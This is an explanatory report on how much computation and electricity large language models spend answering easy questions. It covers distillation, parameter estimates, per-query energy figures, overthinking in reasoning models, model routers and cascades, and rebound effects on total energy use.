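
The student learns from text that is cleaner and more relevant than most of the internet. A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can pass on even more. Ordinary text shows only which token came next, while the teacher also shows how plausible the alternatives were. The student's loss for each token is then:

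−Σ p × ln q

Here p is the teacher's probability for a possible token, q is the student's, and Σ sums over all possible tokens. Suppose the teacher gives three options probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.89. Training pushes the loss toward its minimum of 0.80, which the student reaches when its probabilities match the teacher's. From a single example, the student can learn that the teacher gave the second option twice the probability of the third.

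Google distilled Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-2B from a model with 27 billion parameters, and Meta made Llama-3.2-3B and 1B by removing parts of Llama-3.1-8B and distilling what remained. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2024) judged that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had probably also learned from larger models.

When models from different companies both get an obscure fact wrong, they almost never give the same wrong answer. But Li found that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 gave the same wrong answer as models from each of four other companies in 36% to 50% of such cases, which is consistent with heavy training on other models' outputs. Li treats most of these matches as only suggestive because they depend on few questions.

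However, distillation doesn't explain all of small models' progress. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed models with the larger ones they came from, and only Gemma-2-9B had a higher density than its parent. The others had lost more ability than their smaller size would justify, perhaps because their developers hadn't trained them long enough. Most of the growth in density must therefore have other causes, such as better text and longer training. The 7-million-parameter network that did well on ARC-AGI-1 learned without a large teacher, but it only solves grid puzzles.

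Small general-purpose models are therefore partly an alternative to large models and partly a product of them. If companies stopped training large models, small ones would probably keep improving, but more slowly, and they would have no stronger model to learn new abilities from. Outsiders can't estimate how much slower progress would be, because developers rarely disclose how much of their training text came from other models. Distillation also weakens the complaint that large models are wasteful, because a large model can be worth its training cost for training smaller ones, even if hardly anyone uses it directly.

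### From GPT-4 to ten trillion parameters

Model sizes since GPT-4 are consistent with this. Erdil traces the growth from GPT-1's 117 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion and GPT-4's estimated 1.8 trillion in March 2023. Had the trend continued, models would have had nearly 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024. Instead, the leading models shrank to perhaps 200 billion for GPT-4o and 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

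Estimates of GPT-4o's size are guesses based on its speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens a second for $10 per million tokens, compared with $60 for GPT-4. Erdil used a model of what it costs to run such systems on particular chips to estimate that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

Demand was a major reason for the change to smaller models. ChatGPT had attracted so many users that running the models became a large part of their cost, and smaller ones cost less to run. Chinchilla's results also favored smaller models, and distillation improved them. Reasoning models added another incentive, since users have to wait while a model writes tokens they never see, and smaller models write them faster.

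Erdil expected model sizes to grow again and gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation, due in early 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. Scale recovered unevenly, and GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than the model before it, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. Companies needed time to build larger data centers, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve performance.

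By 2026 the leading models were probably larger than GPT-4, though most of the numbers are uncertain:

| Model | Estimated parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 1.8 trillion | Outside estimate |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 200 billion | Speed and price |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 400 billion | Speed and price |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 4.7 trillion (range 1.5 to 15.1) | Recall of obscure facts |
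| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | 10 trillion | Hardware costs and prices |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 10 trillion | Unconfirmed leak |

The figure for Mythos comes from a LessWrong post, *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*. The figure for Astra comes from Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), published before the model's release. In August, TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (2026) put two Chinese models, Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters and Qwen 3.8 at 3.5 trillion. According to Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model*, TikTok's owner was working on a model with up to 10 trillion.

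Estimated training compute has also begun growing faster again. The highest estimate published by Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database, is for GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, or 47 times Ord's figure for GPT-4. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so others may have used more.

Companies thus returned to very large models as small ones became extremely cheap, even though they had strong reasons to save on computation. But a model's total size is now a poor guide to how much computation it needs per token. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain* estimates that Mythos 5 has 1.3 trillion parameters active at a time, 13% of its total. It puts most open-weight models at about 50 billion active parameters, so they need less computation per token than Llama-3.3-70B, which uses all of its 70 billion.

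## What an easy question costs a large model

The calculation behind an answer depends on how many parameters the model uses for each token and how many tokens it handles. The rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token gives:

operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture of experts uses only some. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, a study by Microsoft researchers, take 300 tokens, or about 225 words, as the length of an ordinary chatbot answer. At that length, three models of very different sizes compare as follows:

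| Model | Active parameters | Operations | Rough energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 3 billion | 1.8 trillion | 0.005 Wh |
| Mixture of experts | 37 billion | 22 trillion | 0.07 Wh |
| Very large dense model | 1 trillion | 600 trillion | 1.8 Wh |

The energy column uses a conversion from Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025). An Nvidia H100, a common data-center chip, can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumes that it runs at a tenth of that speed when answering questions and draws about 1,050 watts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. So 100 trillion operations take about one second and 0.3 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 1,000-watt microwave for about a second.

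The largest model does 333 times as much calculation as the smallest to produce the same answer. The example is plausible, since Claude Mythos 5 has about 1.3 trillion active parameters by one outside estimate.

The number of tokens a model processes affects its compute as much as its size does. If the trillion-parameter model read "What is 2 plus 3?" and replied "5", it would process about ten tokens and need 20 trillion operations. The much smaller QwQ used 58 trillion on its 13 solutions. By Epoch AI's conversion, that took about 0.17 Wh, or what a microwave uses in 0.6 seconds.

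### How data centers share the work

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small selector picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, about one in eighteen. The chips still have to hold all of them in memory. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that the mixture-of-experts design cuts computation and data transfer by a factor of 10 to 100.

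Batching, or serving many users at once, saves energy in a different way, as *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) explains. To write one token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. It does only about one operation for each byte it reads, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. If 32 users need their next token, the chip can read the parameters once for all of them. For a 70-billion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter, each reading moves 35 gigabytes and uses roughly 1.1 joules in an older type of data-center memory, or about 0.03 joules per user when split among 32.

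*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how traffic affects energy use on a server with two Nvidia chips running Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model. When traffic rose from 1 to 16 requests a second, the server's power rose by only 16% while its output rose from 401 to 1,494 tokens a second, so the energy per token fell from 2.96 joules to 0.92. When the same server handled mathematics problems one at a time, it used about 30 joules per token.

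At those rates, a 300-token answer takes about 0.08 Wh on the busy server and 2.5 Wh on the one with a single user. By the formula above, the model would have to be 32 times as large to cause the same increase. The formula counts only operations, which account for only part of the electricity used.

For the same reason, a small model at home can use more energy than a large one in a data center. Adolf calculates from Apple's published figures that a new Mac Studio running Qwen3.8-27B needs at most 15 joules per token, or about 2 Wh for a 500-token answer. This upper limit assumes peak power and an uncompressed model.

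Batching has limits, too, because larger batches tend to make each user wait longer and the chips must store a separate record of every conversation.

Batching may also explain an odd result for mixtures of experts. Oviedo and colleagues estimated energy per answer from the speeds that several open models reached on fully loaded H100 servers. Their estimates for the dense Llama 3.1 models were roughly in line with the models' sizes, at 0.09 Wh for the 70-billion-parameter version and 0.39 Wh for the 405-billion one. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has the same 37 billion active parameters as DeepSeek-V3, was 0.63 Wh, although it needs less than a tenth of the larger Llama's operations. A plausible reason is that different users' tokens are sent to different experts, so the chips still read most of the 671 billion parameters, but each read serves fewer users. The saving should be larger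 for a company with enough users and chips, such as Google.

### Watt-hours per question

In 2025, Google, OpenAI and Epoch AI each published a figure for a typical question. The three figures are close, though they describe different things.

Google's figure is the only one backed by a published measurement. Elsworth and colleagues found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The chips that run the models accounted for 0.14 Wh of this, ordinary processors and memory for 0.06, idle machines kept in reserve for 0.02, and cooling and other overhead for 0.02. The figure includes the smaller models that classify prompts and rank answers, but not training, the internet connection or the user's device.

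"Median" has an unusual meaning here. The researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each of the models behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and took the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. Very long prompts use far more energy than others but hardly affect the result. The figure is therefore a fair description of a typical question, but multiplying it by the number of questions would give a poor estimate of total energy use.

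OpenAI's figure comes from an essay by Sam Altman, quoted in Willison (2025). Altman says an average query uses 0.34 Wh, about what an oven uses in just over a second. Elsworth and colleagues complain that OpenAI didn't explain how it got the number or which equipment it counted.

Epoch AI estimated 0.3 Wh by applying the calculation above to GPT-4o, with a guess of 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens. The estimate includes the server and the data center's overhead but not training. Epoch AI deliberately chose high assumptions. An older and much better-known estimate of 3 Wh assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, far more than in most chats.

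Newer estimates are not far from these numbers, even though Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for Google's median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, and the leading models have changed a great deal since. Ostrovsky's guide *What you need to know about AI energy use*, which Epoch AI updated in July 2026, gives about 0.6 Wh for answering a 100-word message to a free chatbot. That includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the energy for the answer alone is less than double the earlier figure.

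Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to cover the same equipment, namely the whole server plus the building's overhead. For each task, Bahi took the median of the most relevant estimates:

| Task | Energy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting a text into a category with a conventional model | 0.0023 Wh | 0.0011–0.0034 |
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.16–0.99 |
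| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1–34 |
| Task delegated to an AI agent | 150 Wh | 60–290 |

The first row is closest to what critics have in mind. A conventional classifier can often tell whether a review is positive or negative, and a chatbot uses about 150 times as much energy to answer the same question.

The figure for reasoning models has much weaker support than the one for chat, because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modeling study. The tenth, from Oviedo and colleagues, is similar, at 3.9 Wh for an answer of about 5,000 tokens, but it also comes from a model of the hardware rather than a direct measurement.

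Bahi found per-question disclosures from only three AI companies, Google, OpenAI and Mistral, and Mistral's covered emissions and water but not energy. Outsiders have to guess the per-question figures for the leading models of late 2026.

### An easy question in a long conversation

The formula also leaves out the energy used to access information from earlier in the conversation. Each new token depends on the whole conversation so far. A data center stores the intermediate results from processing that text so that it doesn't have to process it again, but the chips still read those results for every token the model generates.

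Rereading stored context hardly matters in a short chat, but it matters a great deal for agents, which may carry a long history of files, commands and test results. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analyzed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, covering 752 tasks and almost a billion tokens. Stored context made up 94.8% of the tokens and the model's output 0.36%, so the system read about 260 stored tokens for every token it wrote.

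A typical request in the engineer's records had a stored context of 153,000 tokens and produced 389 tokens, about as many as an ordinary chat answer. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that the request used 11.5 Wh. If reading the stored context took no energy, their estimate would be 0.66 Wh.

So an easy question can take a lot of computation just because it comes late in a long session. The average stored context grew more than fivefold over a session. Many requests for an explanation led to no actions such as opening a file or running a test, yet the agent still processed 182,000 tokens for the median request of this kind. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that starting each task in a new session would have cut energy use by about 60%. That saving doesn't depend on the size of the model.

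The energy used by a whole agent task is very uncertain. Vartziotis and colleagues' method gives about 250 kWh for the ten weeks, or 330 Wh per task. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator that ignores input, gives about 10 kWh, or 13 Wh per task. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for contexts this long, and both rely on guesses about the size of Anthropic's models.

Luo and colleagues did use meters, but on a much smaller system. Qwen3.8-27B needed about 830 Wh for each software problem on a server doing nothing else. Each output token took 63 times as much energy as on the busy chat server, partly because the chips sat almost idle while the agent ran commands and tests. A commercial service would fill those gaps with other users' work, so it should use less energy per problem.

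### Reasoning past the answer

Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning after it has done enough to answer. The 2024 study in which QwQ produced 13 solutions to "2+3" made the problem well known. Later studies have tried to measure how much of a model's reasoning comes too late to be useful.

Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, found that models wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens after they had already reached their final answer. They tested five open models:

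- DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen in three sizes, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters
- Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B
- Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a mixture of experts

According to the formula, stopping at the right moment would save up to half the computation spent on reasoning. Finding that moment is hard because it is only clear afterwards which answer was the final one. Stopping Qwen3 as soon as successive trial answers agreed cut the tokens by 91%, but accuracy fell from 81.7% to 23.2%.

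Min and colleagues built a more careful program. A small second model compares each step of the reasoning with the step before. When a step only repeats earlier material, the program prompts the main model for a trial answer. It normally stops the reasoning only if two trial answers agree and the model gives its answer a probability above 98%. The program saved 26% of the tokens on average with no loss of accuracy. The rest of the reasoning after the answer may also be wasted, but nobody can yet remove it safely. The test problems were hard ones in mathematics and science, so the percentages may not apply to easy questions.

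Extra reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut off models' reasoning after every line and made them answer immediately. MM-Eureka, a small open model that works with images, was tested on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures. It got 67.9% right with no reasoning and 72.8% with its usual reasoning, but would have got 82.4% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer. The paper mainly tested models of this kind, including R1-VL and VL-Rethinker, and found the same pattern on text with Qwen3 and InternS1.

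That last score overstates what a model could achieve in practice, because a model that can answer after every line will sometimes be right by luck, and nobody can stop it there without already knowing the answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that lucky hits should be most common on multiple-choice questions, but models lost a correct answer about twice as often on open-ended ones. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it probably explains some of it.

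Do larger models waste less? Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, looked for an answer in four simple tasks:

- adding up a list of numbers
- checking whether brackets match
- telling whether a string of digits has an odd or even number of ones
- finding the number at a given position in a list

They used five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and lists of 2 to 500 items.

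Larger models could handle longer lists. On addition, doubling a model's parameters let it handle lists about 60% longer. But the study, published in September, found no strong evidence that larger models wrote shorter reasoning when they answered correctly. If a 70-billion-parameter model writes as many tokens as a 1.5-billion-parameter one for a sum that both can do, it uses about 47 times as much computation to get the same answer.

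This is decent evidence about one model family but weak evidence about large models in general. DeepSeek distilled all five models from the same much larger one, so they may have learned the same long-winded style whatever their size. Laber and colleagues also suggest that current training doesn't explicitly reward short answers. If that is why the answers are long, developers can change the training without changing the size of the model. In the CAPTCHA experiment described at the start of this reference, by contrast, stronger models reasoned less on easy tasks.

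None of these three studies tested a leading closed model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Min and colleagues had to interrupt the reasoning partway, as did Caldarella and colleagues, and companies generally don't allow that for such models. Laber and colleagues needed models of known size, and companies keep the sizes of their leading models secret. The best evidence is indirect. Sun and colleagues found that high effort multiplied the bill for recent models even on tasks they could solve without it. Recent models therefore probably still overthink when users ask for maximum effort, but nobody outside the companies knows how much they overthink at ordinary settings.

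Newer open models limit their thinking somewhat on easier questions. Luo and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B with its extended thinking switched on and off. Thinking increased the number of tokens by 75% on difficult competition problems but only 21% on an easier set. The energy per token stayed the same within 1%, so the extra energy came from the longer answers.

### Every question for a year

The newest count of ChatGPT's traffic that Oviedo and colleagues cite is 2.5 billion queries a day, from July 2025. At Altman's average of 0.34 Wh, that comes to 0.85 gigawatt-hours a day, or about 0.3 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. The International Energy Agency estimates that data centers used roughly 485 TWh in 2025, so ChatGPT's questions would account for about 0.06% of the total. (Bahi cites a lower estimate of 447 TWh from the research firm Gartner, which hardly changes the share.)

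Oviedo and colleagues' own method gives about twice as much, 0.73 gigawatt-hours per billion ordinary queries. They add 31% for networking, spare machines and uneven demand, and count the long answers that pull the average well above the median. On that basis, ChatGPT's share is about 0.14%.

Other chatbots add to this, and use has grown since. Microsoft said in 2026 that leading AI products serve "a few billion queries" a day. A deliberately high guess for the whole world is 10 billion a day, about as many as the main search engines handle. If a tenth of them needed long reasoning, the total would be about 6 TWh a year based on Oviedo and colleagues' figures, or 1.3% of the electricity data centers used in 2025. Even if a reasoning model answered all 10 billion at 4.7 Wh each, the total would be about 17 TWh a year, or 3.5%. Easy questions are only part of this traffic, so their share must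 be smaller.

Most of the electricity that data centers use goes to work other than answering questions. Gartner expects servers designed for AI to account for only 31% of it in 2026, and much of that share goes to building models. Ostrovsky reports that companies use many times as much computation on experiments and abandoned models as on the final training run.

Agents could use far more energy than short questions do. Bahi imagines a billion people who each ask 20 short questions and delegate ten tasks to an agent every day. This would take about 550 TWh a year, nearly as much as Gartner expects all data centers to use in 2026, and the short questions would account for less than half a percent of it. But that total assumes 150 Wh per task, and the other estimates above range from 13 to 830 Wh.

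## Whether using large models for easy questions is waste

Large models use far more computation on easy questions than is needed to answer them. This is waste if someone could get equally good answers with fewer resources, including those spent identifying which questions are easy. Critics tend to think identifying them takes little effort, and defenders disagree.

### A taco recipe and a two-line fix

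Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, doubts that people need a model that can settle famous mathematical conjectures when they want a taco recipe. He compares language models to airliners, which stayed subsonic because halving the time it takes to cross the Atlantic wasn't worth the money and the noise. Larger models might likewise keep getting better in ways that aren't worth the price for most uses.

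Raffel also retells the programmer Simon Willison's account of asking Claude Fable to fix a small display fault in an app. The model built its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks that a weaker model with a ready-made screenshot tool would have done the job better, and that the stronger model's extra ability mainly let its user be lazy.

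But people pay for software largely to save themselves effort. If setting up the tool would have taken Willison half an hour, the model's roundabout method may have been worthwhile. The taco recipe is a better example of waste, because the person asking for it would have nothing to set up.

### A million questions for small models

*Intelligence per Watt* (2025) tests the claim on a million questions. Half come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and half from NaturalReasoning, a set of harder questions, mostly about science, mathematics and computing. More than 20 open models answered them. Each had at most 20 billion active parameters and could run on a powerful desktop computer. For the chat questions, a judge model compared each answer with one from the larger Qwen3-235B, and a tie counted as a success for the small model.

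At least one small model succeeded on 98.4% of the chat questions but only 63.0% of the reasoning questions. In architecture and engineering, the figures were 98.9% for chat and 40.8% for reasoning. The best single model, GPT-OSS-120B, succeeded on 71.3% of all questions, compared with 23.2% for the best small model of 2023.

The researchers' headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it counts a question as answered if any of the 20-odd models got it right, so reaching it would require knowing which model to pick. It also doesn't match the breakdown above, which averages 80.7%. The researchers used 80.7% when they simulated a working system, so that is probably the safer number.

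The small models also had a fairly easy standard to meet in the chat comparison. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion parameters per token, barely more than the limit for the small models, and it was never as strong as the best closed models. The result therefore shows that small models can match a somewhat larger open one on everyday questions. All the questions were in English, and none were part of a long conversation or an agent task.

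To estimate the savings, the researchers simulated a day with 80.2 million questions. A router, a program that decides which model gets each question, chose between four small models on Apple computers and Qwen3-235B in a data center. The savings are relative to sending everything to the large model:

| Router | Energy saved | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80.4% | 73.8% |
| Right 80% of the time | 64.3% | 59.0% |
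| Right 60% of the time | 48.4% | 44.5% |

The savings are large even with a mediocre router. However, the simulation sends every misjudged question to the large model, so the router's mistakes waste electricity but never worsen an answer. A real router also mistakenly sends hard questions to a small model.

The savings also depend on how busy the data center is. The simulated data center answered 16 users at a time. On a newer chip, the researchers found that answering 64 at a time gave 11 to 20 times as many correct answers for the same energy as answering one at a time, so the savings would be smaller with a busier data center. As Adolf would expect, the Apple computers were less efficient than data-center chips running the same models. The savings came from using smaller models, and a company might save even more by running them in its own data center.

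### What people ask, and which model answers

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages by topic. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests, writing 21% and coding help 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about another fifth are for information. These figures exclude companies' enterprise plans and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which OpenAI says probably makes business and technical uses look rarer than they are.

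Advice, writing and looking things up thus account for about 70% of consumer messages. In *Intelligence per Watt*, the best single small model matched Qwen3-235B on 88.9% of chat questions. If that rate applies to these three topics and every other message is hard, one small model could handle about 62% of the traffic. If the other messages are just as easy, it could handle 89%. So, as a rough guess, 60% to 90% of consumer questions are easy by this standard, which allows answers slightly worse than the best model's.

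The guess is rough mainly because a question's topic doesn't determine how hard it is. "Practical advice" covers both the taco recipe and a question about chest pain. Health was the most common subject, at about one conversation in ten, in Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, for which 73,852 Americans shared their ChatGPT conversations over a year. Many health questions are easy to answer, but a wrong answer can do a lot of harm.

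A message also doesn't always show what it is about. The economist David Deming, who co-wrote a 2025 study of ChatGPT use, explains on forklightning that the researchers classified each message together with the ten before it because single messages often lacked context. Some people keep one ongoing conversation that jumps between topics. A router given only the message "Is that safe?" would lack the same context.

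Larger datasets don't necessarily make it possible to identify easy questions. *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's ChatGPT Usage explorer in October, which draws on metadata from 8.3 million messages. But whether a question was easy can't be determined from metadata, because it depends on the text and on how well a smaller model would have answered.

In April 2025 only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*, and the rest mostly used models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, which usually fell far short of the best available. Most consumers' easy questions have therefore probably gone to a cheaper model, because of the user's plan rather than the question's difficulty. The drawback is that free users' hard questions go to the cheaper model too. Companies don't publish the sizes of their default models, so outsiders can't tell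 how much computation an even smaller one would save.

Businesses are moving toward larger models. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) examines requests to its large reasoning models on two business plans. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that from April to November 2026, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for these models but only 1.4-fold overall. The large models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold.

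Some of this growth surely reflects harder work. But the share of messages sent to large models was only 1.18 times as high for the average user in a research department as for the average business user. If research questions are much harder, this small difference suggests that many people choose a model by habit or company policy. Departments tended to increase their use faster where GPT-5.6 had improved more on a test of professional tasks, but the correlation was weak, at 0.34.

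### What a mistake costs

Defenders of large models can accept all this and still argue that the electricity costs too little to worry about. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, a typical answer that takes 0.3 Wh uses $0.00006 worth of electricity. One second of work by someone who earns $20 an hour costs about $0.0056, more than 90 times as much. If a large model's clearer answer saves the user even one second, the time saved is worth far more than the electricity.

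The same arithmetic can count against large models. A reasoning model that uses 4.7 Wh costs about a tenth of a cent in electricity. If it keeps the same worker waiting for an extra 30 seconds, the wait costs 17 cents. For an easy question, the delay is a much stronger reason than the energy to use a quick model.

Electricity is only part of what an answer costs a company, since chips, buildings and staff also cost money. Suppose that switching to a smaller model saves $0.005 per question altogether, and that each mistake costs the user $1. Switching pays if:

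s > Δe × m

- s is the saving per question.
- Δe is the increase in the share of wrong answers.
- m is the cost of a mistake.

With these numbers, switching pays only if the smaller model adds less than 0.5 percentage points of error. The limit changes a great deal with the cost of a mistake:

| A mistake costs | For example | Extra errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $0.056 | Ten seconds to ask again | 9 in 100 |
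| $1 | Three minutes of confusion | 1 in 200 |
| $20 | An hour of lost work | 1 in 4,000 |
| $1,000 | A faulty order or contract | 1 in 200,000 |

The savings from using a small model easily justify it for a taco recipe. To justify using it for a contract, its answers would have to be almost exactly as good as the large model's, and confirming that would require testing hundreds of thousands of cases.

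Existing results can't simply go into the formula. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Luna scored 23 percentage points lower than GPT-6.2 Astra, which would make switching worthwhile only if mistakes cost about two cents. But the exam's designers picked questions that models get wrong, so the gap on ordinary questions should be much smaller. In *Intelligence per Watt*, the best small model did worse than Qwen3-235B on 11% of chats, but a worse answer is often just clumsier or less complete rather than wrong.

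If a question is strictly trivial, a small model answers it as well as a large one, so using the large model is waste by definition. The defense of large models applies to questions that look trivial but that a small model answers less well.

### How routers choose, and how they fail

RouteLLM, a well-known router, learned from records of which of two models' answers people preferred. For each new question, a router of this kind estimates the probability that the small model's answer will be good enough. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the small model answers; otherwise, the large one does. *Intelligence per Watt* reports that RouteLLM has cut costs by up to 85% while keeping performance at GPT-4's level, and that it routes 70% to 85% of real questions correctly.

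If the large model would answer a question correctly, sending it to the small model pays on average only when the small model's chance of being right exceeds 1 − s/m, where s is the saving and m is the cost of a mistake. With a saving of $0.005 and a $1 mistake, that threshold is 99.5%. A router's confidence may exceed it on some questions even if overall accuracy is 70% to 85%. But a router with such a high threshold sends fewer questions to the small model, so it saves less than in the simulation.

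Some routers choose a model by comparing the question with earlier ones that have similar wording or meaning, while others have a small language model choose. A question that looks familiar can fool either kind. On *Humanity's First Exam*, some models given an altered version of a well-known puzzle answered the original version. A router could easily make the same mistake, label the altered puzzle as easy, and send it to a small model, which would be especially likely to miss the change.

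A cascade avoids judging the question in advance. The small model answers first, something checks the answer, and the large model takes over if the check fails. Suppose the small model costs $0.0005 per question, the large one costs $0.0055, and the small model's answers pass the check 80% of the time. The average cost is then:

$0.0005 + 0.2 × $0.0055 = $0.0016

This is 71% less than using the large model every time, if the check is free. Running a program's tests is close to a free and reliable check. Nobody has such a check for advice about a difficult boss, and using a large model to judge the answer would use up much of the saving.

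Adjustable effort instead keeps the same model and changes how much it reasons before answering. Each token still takes the same amount of computation, so lower effort saves computation only by producing fewer tokens. Choosing the level in advance also requires judging how hard the question is, which the models tested by Sun and colleagues couldn't do reliably. Starting at low effort and raising it after a failed check worked better for them, and is a cascade within one model.

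Switching models in the middle of a long conversation can even increase the amount of calculation, because the new model can't use the old one's stored results and has to process the whole conversation again. In the Claude Code records analyzed by Vartziotis and colleagues, a typical request had 153,000 stored tokens and produced 389 new ones. By the rule of thumb used throughout this report, a model with 1.3 trillion active parameters needs about 1,000 trillion operations to generate 389 tokens, while a model with only 50 billion needs about 15,000 trillion to process the stored conversation. Chips process existing text more efficiently than they generate new text, so the difference in energy would be smaller, but the switch would probably save nothing unless the small model handled many more requests afterward.

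Running several models also takes extra work, because a company has to test each one, update it and check that it is safe. Splitting users among more models can also mean smaller batches, which use more energy per token. These drawbacks matter little to a company with a billion users, but they may be reason enough for a firm that handles a few thousand questions a day to send everything to one good model.

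### The rise and retreat of GPT-5's router

OpenAI ran the largest public trial of routing when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. A router analyzed each ChatGPT question and chose either a fast, cheap model or a slower, more expensive reasoning model, as dev.ua's *OpenAI is removing the automatic model selection system in ChatGPT* describes. The router broke down for part of the first day, which Sam Altman said made GPT-5 seem much less capable than it was. Many users also resented losing older models, especially GPT-4o, which OpenAI soon restored for paying users.

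ChatGPT's model router increased the use of expensive models among free users, although people often discuss routers as a way to save money. According to *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025), the share of free users' activity that involved reasoning models rose from under 1%, when users chose models themselves, to 7% with the router. Some of these users presumably had hard questions and got better answers as a result.

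On December 11, 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching between models for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Their questions then went to GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they chose a reasoning model. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept automatic switching.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* explains the change as a way to save money. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* says the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users because people preferred a quick answer to a better one. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that people have learned to expect faster technology to be better, and that OpenAI should teach them otherwise.

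Both explanations could be true, since a company has little reason to pay more for answers that drive users away. The users' impatience may also have been reasonable. If most of their questions were easy, a router that slowed down even a few of them would have been a nuisance. A router can therefore fail commercially even if it judges difficulty fairly well.

ChatGPT continued to switch between models automatically. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* described Instant as the model that answered when the router classified a request as not needing reasoning, or when users had run out of credits for heavier models. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June, describes Instant as the default for all logged-in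 users and mentions "a single auto-switching system". By then, ChatGPT used a fast model for ordinary requests and slower reasoning for harder tasks.

Other companies use parts of the same approach. Google's 2025 energy study covered several models behind the Gemini app, including small ones that classify prompts. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has offered an effort control that lets users choose how much computation the model uses. The complaint that a company's largest model answers every trivial question is therefore out of date for consumer chatbots, but it still applies to business users who pick the strongest model and never change the setting.

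### Cheaper answers and total use

Even if routers work, they may not reduce AI's total energy use. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Economists now call this the Jevons paradox. In a milder version, called a rebound, extra use cancels only part of the saving.

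Suppose a new method halves the energy per answer. If people ask 50% more questions as a result, total energy falls by a quarter instead of half, which is called a rebound. If they ask three times as many, total energy rises by half, which is the Jevons paradox. More generally, if energy per answer falls by a factor of k and demand rises by a factor of k^ε, total energy changes by a factor of k^(ε−1). It rises only if ε, the elasticity of demand, is greater than 1.

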